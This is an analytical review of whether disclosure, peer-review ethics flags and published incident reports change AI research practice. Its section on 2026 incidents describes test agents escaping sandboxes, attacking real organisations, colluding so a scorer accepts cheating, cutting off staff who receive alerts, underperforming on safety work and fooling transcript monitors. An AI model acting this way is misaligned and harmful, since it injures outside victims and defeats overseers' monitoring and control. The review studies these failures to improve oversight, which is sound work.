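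Authors also break promises that have nothing to do with ethics. *Commitment Checklist* (2026) used language models to compare the promises authors made in rebuttals at ICLR 2025 and EMNLP 2024 with the final versions of their papers. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), which summarises the results, ICLR authors made an average of 11.8 promises per paper and broke about 25% of them, often by leaving out experiments. Those papers had been accepted, so rejection can't explain the broken promises. Without a similar count for rejected papers, it is unclear whether authors break ethical promises more readily than technical ones.

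The review process for the newest papers in the study was also disrupted. Halfway through the 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in ICLR's review software and released the identities of many authors and reviewers (ICLR, 2026). After reports of threats and attempted collusion, ICLR froze the discussion and reset every score to its value before the rebuttals. That year accounts for 1,100 of the 2,498 flags, so many of the exchanges about ethics were cut short.

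Nishi's team also asked 25 researchers for interviews, and three accepted. The first said the resubmission was "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics, and thought peer review was "mostly to filter out papers". The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This researcher compared review to a coin flip.

The second interviewee fits this pattern less well. Their team cut part of the project from the paper and rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, but also recruited 5,000 participants to label data again. The relabeling was a lot of new research work, though the interviewee said the main criticism was about presentation and called peer review "an editorial process". Three people can't show what most authors think, but this case suggests that authors may change their research substantially without believing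 that reviewers changed its direction.

### Would the authors have made the changes anyway?

The 17% figure doesn't show that flags caused the changes, because there was no comparison group. Authors revise rejected papers even when no one has raised an ethical concern, and they may add a safety evaluation to make a paper more convincing. If 12% of similar papers without flags had gained the same kinds of protection, the flags would account for only about 5 percentage points of the 17.

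Evidence from journals suggests that authors generally prefer rewriting a paper to redoing the work. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) reports that authors made changes in response to 81.8% of reviewers' comments that called for a reply. They made changes for 36 of 37 requests to discuss limitations, but for only 16 of 43 requests for different or additional analyses and 16 of 31 comments about problems with the methodology. These authors were still trying to satisfy the same reviewers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Nishi's, but they suggest that reluctance to change methods isn't specific to ethics.

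Flags depend partly on luck, so unflagged papers could serve as a comparison group. If only one reviewer in four or five raises a concern, an equally worrying paper may go unflagged because it went to other reviewers. Researchers could match flagged and unflagged papers by topic, score and type of data, then compare how many in each group added the same protections. ICLR's organisers could do this better than outsiders because they know who the reviewers are and which of them flag papers often.

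The other large gap is that Nishi and colleagues traced only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. The remaining 1,411 include any projects that their authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be a much bigger change than adding a consent form. They probably also include papers that were abandoned for other reasons, were under confidential review elsewhere, or were missed by the search. Many authors whose papers were flagged in 2026 had little time to resubmit.

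The possible results are very far apart:

| Assumption about the 1,411 untraced papers | Papers changed because of a flag | Share of 1,857 |
|---|---|---|
| None changed because of a flag | 76 | 4% |
| One in ten did | 76 + 141 = 217 | 12% |
| All did | 76 + 1,411 = 1,487 | 80% |

The 80% figure is very implausible, because most reviewers in the closely studied cases were worried about something else, and a technical failing is a more likely reason to abandon a paper than a flag. But the true share could also be below 4%, because that figure assumes that flags caused all 76 observed changes. The share would be zero if the authors would have made those changes anyway and no untraced paper changed because of a flag.

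The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR presumably accepted. Reviewers had the most influence over these authors, some of whom may have changed their methods to get accepted. NeurIPS used this influence in 2021, when it accepted several papers on condition that their authors address ethical concerns. So the 17% describes what happens after a conference can no longer influence a paper, and ethics review may work better before then.

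The result is also hard to apply to decisions about what a model can access. ICLR's flags cover six categories, and the 25 closely studied cases were about harmful applications, fairness, responsible research practice, or privacy, security and safety. Nishi and colleagues don't report how many flags concerned what a model could access. When they mention changes to "data access", they mean who can obtain a dataset.

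A resubmission may not show whether a review changed the access researchers give their agents. A team can make a dataset safer after a reviewer complains, for example by removing names, but the danger from an agent's unsupervised web access during an experiment has passed by the time the paper is reviewed. Rerunning the experiment offline would produce a different result without undoing anything the agent had done, so a sensible team might leave the paper alone and restrict its next agent. Detecting this change would require following the same researchers to their next project.

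### Do later papers take up earlier suggestions?

A warning can also influence people who had nothing to do with the original paper. Papers on language processing often end with suggestions for future work, which later papers may follow in a similar way. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues, November 2026) estimated how often they did, on a much larger scale.

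The team extracted 72,070 suggestions from 23,113 papers published between 1979 and 2025. For each suggestion, they looked for later papers that cited the original or had a similar abstract. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify from each candidate's abstract whether the paper had carried out the suggestion fully, partly or not at all. They counted full and partial matches as "addressed".

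By this measure, later papers addressed 50% of the suggestions, and 62.9% of those had a follow-up within two years. In 93.1% of the addressed cases, the follow-up shared no authors with the original paper, so researchers often do work that others have suggested.

These percentages are rough. Two people checked 200 of the model's judgments and often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.38 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The stricter checker accepted only 73% of the matches the model counted, and multiplying 50% by 0.73 gives a more cautious estimate of about 37%. That calculation removes false matches but doesn't add follow-ups the search missed. The 200 cases also included many chosen for their difficulty, so the correction may not apply to the whole collection.

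Researchers followed some kinds of suggestion more than others:

| Kind of suggestion | Share addressed |
|---|---|
| Apply the work to a practical use | 65.8% |
| Extend it to new data, languages or tasks | 53.8% |
| Start a new line of research | 53.7% |
| Fix a limitation | 44.7% |

Defence against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) had the lowest rate among 14 themes, at 37.3%. This theme and the row on limitations are the closest to safety warnings. Boriceanu and colleagues suggest that limitations can be technically difficult to fix, and that researchers may not see how to turn a fix into a separate paper.

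That explanation matters for warnings about access because they often call for work that nobody would publish separately. WebGPT suggests tripwire tests, which are closer to an ordinary suggestion for future work because they could lead to a new paper with a method and results. It also calls for a higher burden of proof, but that would require researchers to do more checking or to hold back, and neither is likely to earn them a publication.

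Even a high rate wouldn't show that the earlier paper influenced later work, because many groups work on the same obvious problems and the search included papers that never cited the original. The method would also miss most changes in access, because the model judged the later papers by their abstracts, and authors usually describe a closed network or a storage limit in the methods section or an appendix. The study shows that researchers often take up published ideas when they can build a paper on them, but it provides little evidence about whether they follow warnings that only slow their work.

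### Three proposed remedies

Nishi and colleagues mainly recommend that an ethics flag follow a paper to the next conference. Authors would confidentially disclose the type of concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then examine the issue again. This would directly address dropped promises, because authors would have to explain the flag to a new reviewer.

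The usual objection to disclosing a paper's past rejections is that it could prejudice reviewers. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Prior and Prejudice*, a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers each assessed one of 19 machine-learning papers. Those told that another conference had rejected the paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 people for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*. Of these, 41% ranked this prejudice as the most important effect of publishing rejected papers and their reviews, and about 30% said they sometimes avoid conferences that do so.

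Nishi's team try to prevent the bias by keeping the flag from the ordinary reviewers and the area chairs. That should help, but the scheme still relies on authors to report their own flags. ICLR's flags are public and easy to check, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Authors might not volunteer the information. Stelmakh and colleagues mention that ICFP, a programming conference, stopped letting authors upload past reviews because nobody had done so the year before. A compulsory declaration, like the one NeurIPS had in 2020 for changes to rejected papers, would get more answers but would give dishonest authors an advantage over honest ones. It would also make some authors answer repeatedly for a concern that one reviewer had raised by mistake.

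The second recommendation is to review the ethics of a project before the experiments begin. Conferences could require a short early submission about data collection and experimental design, and accept full papers only from authors who had sent one. Hantke and colleagues describe similar proposals from security researchers, one to register studies in advance, as medical researchers do, and another to share review boards between institutions. Early review would be especially useful for access decisions, because a reviewer could ask about an open network while the team could still close it. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) suggests asking for ethics statements when authors register their abstracts, a week before the paper is due. That might produce more thoughtful statements, but it would be too late to influence most experiments.

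The main difficulty with early review is the amount of work. ICLR's reviewers flagged 1,100 papers in 2026, but an early review would have to cover every project that might become a submission, since nobody would know in advance which ones were worrying. The *Insights* dataset contains 11,431 papers for ICLR 2025 alone. Plans also change. If a team added a browser or another tool three weeks into a project, the approved description would be wrong unless the team went through another review.

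Researchers may also resent the extra requirement. Hantke's team interviewed 20 security researchers, and several warned that too much regulation could cause a backlash and encourage empty compliance, such as ethics sections written by a language model. USENIX Security surprised many authors when it made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. It rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mostly because the section was missing. A conference could reduce the burden by reviewing in advance only projects whose agents will have a network connection or real credentials, though it would have to trust authors to report that their projects qualify.

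The third recommendation is to choose ethics reviewers who know the field. Authors are more likely to dismiss a criticism if they think the reviewer has misunderstood the work, and two of the three interviewees made a similar complaint. Technical knowledge matters especially for access, since a reviewer who doesn't know how containers work can't judge whether one is likely to keep a model isolated. Hantke and colleagues cite earlier work that found a lack of such expertise on institutional ethics boards.

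However, a reviewer from the same field may share its bad habits. Several authors in the 25 cases defended themselves by citing the conventions of their discipline. A colleague who follows the same conventions would probably have accepted that defence or never raised the concern. Someone who routinely runs agents with an open network may not think to question the practice in another team's paper. Pairing a specialist with an outsider would reduce this problem, but conferences would then have to find two suitable people for each flagged paper.

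## Did the incident reports of 2026 change how AI companies work?

Unlike peer reviewers, who see an experiment only after it has finished, a company can stop one within the hour. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each admitted that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations. All three published dates for what they found and did, so outsiders can see whether each change came before or after an announcement. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and AISI's *Incident Report*.

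| Date in 2026 and disclosure | Who chose or forced it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July: Hugging Face reports a break-in | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 21 July: OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had gone public | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests two days later |
| 30 July: Anthropic reports three break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic, after that review | New monitoring and stricter rules for outside testers |
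| 4 August: AISI reports 19 unsanctioned actions by agents | AISI | AISI plans tighter internet controls and live monitoring |
| 26 August: OpenAI's technical report, and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, which asked for the investigation and set its scope | A member of Congress asks Anthropic for a report of similar depth |
| 31 August: Anthropic describes its pauses and new controls | Anthropic, with questions from Congress outstanding | Outside tests resume under the new rules |
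| After 31 August: Anthropic reports a fourth break-in | Anthropic, which found it while preparing material for METR | New tests before release for the behaviour behind the incidents |

### What access did the testers think they had given?

Agents in OpenAI's training runs and hacking tests were leaving one another messages on an internal server by 12 May and using it to reach the internet by 26 May. OpenAI had believed that agents in many of these runs and tests could only fetch software packages from that server, and couldn't reach the internet or talk to agents in other runs.

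OpenAI staff had several chances to act on this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit software flaws, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

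Anthropic made a simpler mistake. It told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, supplied by a company called Irregular, had a live connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the connection until late July. In six runs, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, and in one case reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

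AISI knew exactly what access it had given. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's, and it had switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

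Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with Sol. These rates aren't reliable for comparing the models, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

An access record for AISI's test would have been accurate, but it would not have prevented the incident. The decision to allow open internet access was out of date. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

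### Did one company's disclosure lead another to check?

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic writes that it began a large review of its own hacking tests in response. The review started on 23 July. That day staff found transcripts in which Claude might have used the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents. They notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

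OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, and Anthropic halted testing because of what the review found. If the first transcripts had shown no problems, Anthropic might have continued testing. In its August post, Anthropic says it paused tests by outside partners and paused its own tests for a shorter time.

Anthropic probably would not have found the incidents soon on its own. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them (Casar, 2026), though he was pressing for more information and had reason to put this harshly. Anthropic also had an interest in looking diligent, but crediting a rival with prompting the review did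 nothing for its image, which makes that part of its account easier to believe.

Anthropic's deliberate search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. The company learned of it about seven months later, in August, when staff collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation came across another set in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

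OpenAI's disclosure also seems to have influenced a change that Anthropic's own incidents gave it little reason to make. In those incidents, Claude had used an open connection, so the sandbox's barriers hadn't failed. Anthropic still moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and expanded its efforts to have models look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic writes that OpenAI's disclosure made clear that it should focus on hardening the sandbox itself. This is a case of one company naming another's incident as the reason for a particular precaution. None of the papers on later research systems cited The AI Scientist's warning as a reason for their safeguards. Anthropic's precaution wasn't entirely new, because it had been using models to probe its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview.

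The technical details were also useful in a way that a short announcement wouldn't have been. Anthropic built simulations that drew on the Hugging Face incident to study how its own models behaved, and it thanked OpenAI for publishing the information.

The same disclosure had no visible effect on AISI. Its agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI's announcement, and AISI discovered them because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI's staff may not have thought the warning applied to them, because OpenAI had described agents getting out of a closed environment and AISI had left its own open on purpose.

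Anthropic had more relevant information. By 24 July, a day before the first of AISI's cases, it knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. Most of AISI's cases involved the same model. Neither Anthropic's posts nor AISI's summary mentions either organisation warning the other in those days. A direct warning that week might have done more good than any public report.

Nor did these examples make every company quick to publish, as the long delays at Meta and Google show.

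Hugging Face's disclosure may have helped OpenAI to recognise its part in the break-in. When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was only checking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a separate alert led its staff to files the agents had stored, which contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI would presumably have contacted the owner of the credentials anyway, but it helped that Hugging Face was already investigating and had said so.

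### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package server from the systems that run its agents' code. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model that drove most of the break-in. It later paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and searched the records of millions of past runs for similar behaviour.

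The change in monitoring may matter most. Software that reads models' reasoning must now cover all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when people received an alert but let the test continue.

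OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen yet. In the technical report, OpenAI lists its new controls under "Changes made", but describes several as still in development, including a tool for halting tests across the whole company.

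Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and most training had resumed by 31 August. It built a classifier that looks for agents trying to get out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

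- Keep the internet off by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Before testing, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision.
- Check that the task has a solution.
- Give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may be false.
- Monitor runs as they happen, and end any that go outside the agreed scope.

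The advice about solvable tasks fits what happened at all three organisations. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. At AISI, faulty prompts led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic could also have learned this lesson from its own incidents, since Claude could not reach its intended target in two of the July incidents.

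AISI's response is mostly plans. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so this approach isn't new. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

Anthropic says it transferred 150 engineers to security as part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer as part of its reaction to the incidents. Most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults. An AI company can evidently make expensive safety changes without a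 scandal, since Anthropic made both of these before it had any public incident to answer for. It made them because it was worried about attackers, its growing use of agents and problems in its own training.

### Did the changes work?

Anthropic tested its new monitors on known incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and they treated this as true. In a simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls the lower rate concerning too, though it isn't sure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet.

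Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Researchers later reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model acted recklessly and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing.

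This matters for anyone who learned from the first report. A laboratory that read it in July could reasonably have closed its network connections without changing how it trained its model. Anthropic had said that the July account might change, and waiting two months for a better one would have left other laboratories with open connections. But quick disclosure needs a follow-up, which some readers of the first report will never see.

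OpenAI continued to have problems with monitoring. Its August plan centred on alerts to staff, but in one of the cases it reported in October, agents cut off the people who received them. Its monitors also failed to flag Astra's underperformance on safety research. None of these cases involved a break-in at another company, so the changes made after the Hugging Face incident may still have helped. But the cases show that monitors need protection from the agents they watch. A company that monitors more will also find more problems, so a rise in reports is poor evidence that its agents are behaving worse.

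Outsiders have had little chance to check OpenAI's account. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They found that around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and that agents worked together for days to make the test's scorer accept cheating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But the dates excluded the alert of 27 June and the signs in May. The public has only OpenAI's account of why staff who saw the warnings didn't stop the tests, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing what happened.

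The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants later investigations to go further by giving outside experts broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes some way towards this. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

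### Disclosure, the damage or outside pressure?

The first emergency measures can't have been a response to publicity. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, a week before it published anything, and OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym two days before its announcement. Any competent organisation would try to stop an attack it had just discovered, whether or not it expected to tell anyone.

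The larger changes are harder to explain. Two incidents at OpenAI in July allow a rough comparison, because only the second became public at the time. In the first, agents took control of an internal server and crashed it, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days. After the second, OpenAI paused important training for two weeks and changed its rules on monitoring. Publicity may account for some of that difference, but the second incident was also much worse. It had an outside victim, and agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI also cites the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a reason for the new safeguards, so it might have introduced some of them anyway.

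Pressure from Congress came too late to explain Anthropic's first steps. Casar's first letter is dated 10 August, 18 days after the company stopped its tests. The letter may have influenced what Anthropic published later. Casar asked whether the company could confirm that there had been only three incidents, and Anthropic then disclosed a fourth, though it attributes the discovery to its work for METR. The companies' published accounts contain no evidence of complaints from customers, who may have complained in private.

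Pressure and disclosure are also difficult to separate, because people outside a company can press it only about what they know. In the September letter, Casar used OpenAI's report as a standard for Anthropic. OpenAI had isolated the model at the centre of its incident and delayed its largest training run, and Casar asked whether Anthropic would do the same. He also asked whether it would publish a report of comparable depth, and by what date. Without OpenAI's report, he would have found it much harder to ask for anything so specific.

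Anthropic's review is the best-supported effect of disclosure. It began two days after OpenAI's announcement, when nobody at Anthropic knew about the company's own incidents and there was no public pressure over them. The damage at Hugging Face was part of the reason for the review, but Anthropic could react to it only because someone had publicly disclosed its cause.

### Warnings without a victim

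Anthropic's earlier system cards had already described milder forms of the behaviour behind its incidents, including models that reasoned their way towards a convenient conclusion or took reckless steps to finish a task. These descriptions didn't lead anyone to check whether the test machines were offline. A year before its own incident, AISI had published guidance on sandboxing that advised evaluators to fit the sandbox to the test. It still ran the test involved in the incident with unrestricted internet access.

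According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases of leading developers' agents defying their users, escaping from tests or inventing results. The total shows that the problem is common, but a security team can't do much with it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline. Staff could answer this by searching stored transcripts, and they had found three incidents by the end of the following day. A general warning that models may behave recklessly is just as true, but staff couldn't have used it to decide which records to search. Anthropic also couldn't easily dismiss the case as somebody else's problem, because it involved a close competitor running the same kind of test.

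A specific question can also be too narrow. Anthropic's first search covered only the runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, so it missed the fourth incident. Asking whether a model could have reached the internet would not have helped AISI, because its agents were supposed to be online.

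## Where has disclosure been shown to change behaviour, and why there?

Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's announcement, but nobody can know what it would have done without that announcement. Researchers usually address this problem by comparing authors or companies that disclose, or face publicity, with similar ones that don't. The cases involving AI agents have no such comparison group, and neither did the ICLR resubmission study. Researchers in medicine, computer security and public policy have come closer, with results ranging from almost no effect to large changes in products.

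### Better reports, or better research?

Many journals endorse the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a paper on live animals should report, such as how the animals lived and whether the scientists assigned them to groups at random. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors for a completed checklist improves reporting. The researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015 to PLOS ONE, a large online journal. For half of them, the journal emailed the authors to request the checklist, with a page number for each item. It handled the rest as usual. The authors, editors and reviewers didn't know that a trial was under way. The journal accepted 672 manuscripts, and trained assessors scored these against 38 items without knowing which authors had received the request.

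No paper in either group met every item. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items with the request and 36.8% without it. The only statistically significant improvement was in describing the animals' living conditions, which 74.1% of papers in the checklist group did, compared with 52.1% in the other group. Papers in the checklist group did slightly better on 28 other items and worse on six, so the request may have had a small general effect that the trial could not confirm.

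Authors can easily add living conditions to a paper at the last minute, because a laboratory knows its lighting and feeding schedules. Blinding, which means keeping the people who measure the results from knowing which animals received the treatment, has to be done during the experiment, so authors who hadn't done it could only say so. About 19% of papers in each group reported blinding. If journals asked about an agent's network rules, authors would probably answer as readily as they do about living conditions, since the answer is usually in a configuration file. They might be less willing to report that they never ran a boundary test.

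PLOS ONE never compared the completed checklists with the papers, and it let papers proceed without a checklist after asking for one twice. Authors could therefore fill in the checklist badly without consequences. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018. Of these, 18 claimed to follow ARRIVE, and none came close to full compliance. Three included a checklist, but the answers didn't always match the paper, and some authors had marked important information on animal welfare as "not relevant".

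Hair and colleagues contrast their result with reports that papers improved at ten Nature journals, which made a different checklist compulsory and involved their editors heavily. Those reports compared papers from before and after the change, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but they suggest that somebody has to read the answers for a checklist to work.

Clinical trials have a similar checklist called CONSORT. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. Papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61) to explain properly how the researchers had kept the people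 enrolling patients from knowing which treatment the next patient would get (allocation concealment).

None of those evaluations was randomised, and journals that endorse CONSORT may already be more careful than those that don't. "Endorsement" could mean anything from a favourable editorial to a compulsory form, and Turner and colleagues couldn't find out how strictly editors enforced CONSORT. Three of the five reviewers also led its development.

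Neither study measured whether the research itself improved. At PLOS ONE, the animal experiments were already over when the email arrived, so the checklist could have changed only how they were reported. A medical team that knows about CONSORT from the start might conceal its allocation because it will have to describe how it did so. But the figures would improve in the same way if a team that had always concealed allocation began reporting it.

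### Changes in products

Products are easier to check than laboratories. An audit called Gender Shades tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and publicly named three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and Face++. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) later compared these companies with Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named.

Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Both companies could presumably have read the first audit and tested their own software, so general knowledge of the problem was apparently not enough to make them fix it.

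This is some of the best evidence that publicity can change what an AI company does, but it comes from five companies that were not randomly assigned to groups. Amazon and Kairos weren't in the first audit, so they have no earlier scores. They may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which test they had failed and could have concentrated on passing it. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote of auditing in general that "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits".

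Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish a software flaw or report it only to the vendor. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were faster to patch severe flaws and flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had good contacts at the vendors and added its own analysis. So part of the benefit may come from explaining the flaw clearly to the right person, as well as from publishing it.

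Those estimates depend on how the researchers adjusted for differences between flaws. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team released, and found that the raw curve didn't fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The estimates and the raw curve could both be right if the flaws that became public were harder to fix or were in slower vendors' products. Without random assignment, it is hard to know whether a statistical model has corrected for all such differences.

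For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers surveyed 32,111 model cards (documentation pages for AI models) on Hugging Face. They also ran an experiment in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then tracked weekly downloads. They describe the new cards as "moderately correlated" with an increase in downloads, which is cautious wording given that they added the cards themselves.

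That experiment measured how users responded, not how developers did. If better documentation attracts users, developers have a reason to write more of it, but not necessarily to make the model safer. A frank card might even put users off and reduce downloads. An access record could have the same problem if readers rewarded length and polish regardless of whether the access was sensible.

### When do disclosure rules work?

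*From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) studied 15 American disclosure systems and found that some worked very well and others didn't work at all. *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, examines eight of the best-studied systems in more detail. According to the book, a successful rule starts a cycle in which an organisation publishes facts, people use them to make a different choice, and the organisation notices and changes its behaviour to win those people back. The cycle can break at any step.

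Los Angeles County makes restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners understand the grade at once, see it while choosing where to eat, and can easily go elsewhere. Early research linked the grades to higher revenue for clean restaurants, better hygiene and fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness, though this was a single county, where other things could also have reduced illness.

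| What the organisation discloses | Rating in *Full Disclosure* | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | Highly effective | Investors, often through brokers and analysts |
| Restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County | Highly effective | Diners |
| Mortgage lending by race, gender, income and area | Highly effective | Community groups, and regulators reviewing bank mergers |
| Nutrients in packaged food | Moderately effective | Shoppers who understand the labels |
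| Toxic releases from each factory | Moderately effective | Regulators, environmental groups and plant managers |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderately effective | Manufacturers choosing suppliers, but few workers |
| Results of heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania | Ineffective | Patients in principle, though the data are hard to find and interpret |
| Planned factory closures and mass layoffs | Ineffective | Workers, once the employer has already decided |

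The pattern is persuasive, but the same team judged both how well each rule fitted its theory and how well the rule had worked. The toxic-release rule also did better than the theory would suggest, having a moderate effect even though hardly anyone looks up factory emissions before choosing a home. One reason may be that it made companies add up their emissions, often for the first time. Some chief executives said that having to sign the reports made them pay attention to the total, so disclosure can change an organisation before outsiders read the reports.

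### Access records and risk discussions

In the face-analysis audit, the published software flaws and the restaurant grades, people received specific, comparable facts about a named organisation, and somebody was in a position to respond. The PLOS ONE checklist asked named authors for specific facts, but nobody checked the answers, so a poor one had no consequences.

#### Specific and comparable facts

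An access record can easily meet this condition. "Network closed during the experiment, no credentials, two-hour cap" means much the same in any paper, so readers can compare such records across papers. They can't compare general risk discussions this way. *Full Disclosure* distinguishes factual disclosure from warnings, which urge caution without giving people the information to judge for themselves. Its example of a failed signal is the American colour code for terrorist threats, which came with advice to "be alert to suspicious activity" but no information about what kind of attack to expect or where. A paragraph warning that agents "could be misused" gives other researchers about as little information.

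The comparison is weak because access settings don't measure danger directly. Journalists made a similar mistake when they ranked factories by pounds of toxic chemicals released, though a small amount of one chemical can be worse than a large amount of another. The danger also depends on the model, so a single letter grade for access would be misleading. Organisations can also improve their numbers without improving anything else. Some factories cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it, and a laboratory could call its network "restricted" while allowing access to thousands of sites.

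#### A named party

An access record shows what a particular team did, so readers know whom to question and about which experiment. A risk discussion usually concerns unnamed people who might misuse the work later, so even readers who agree with it may have no reason to expect the authors to do anything.

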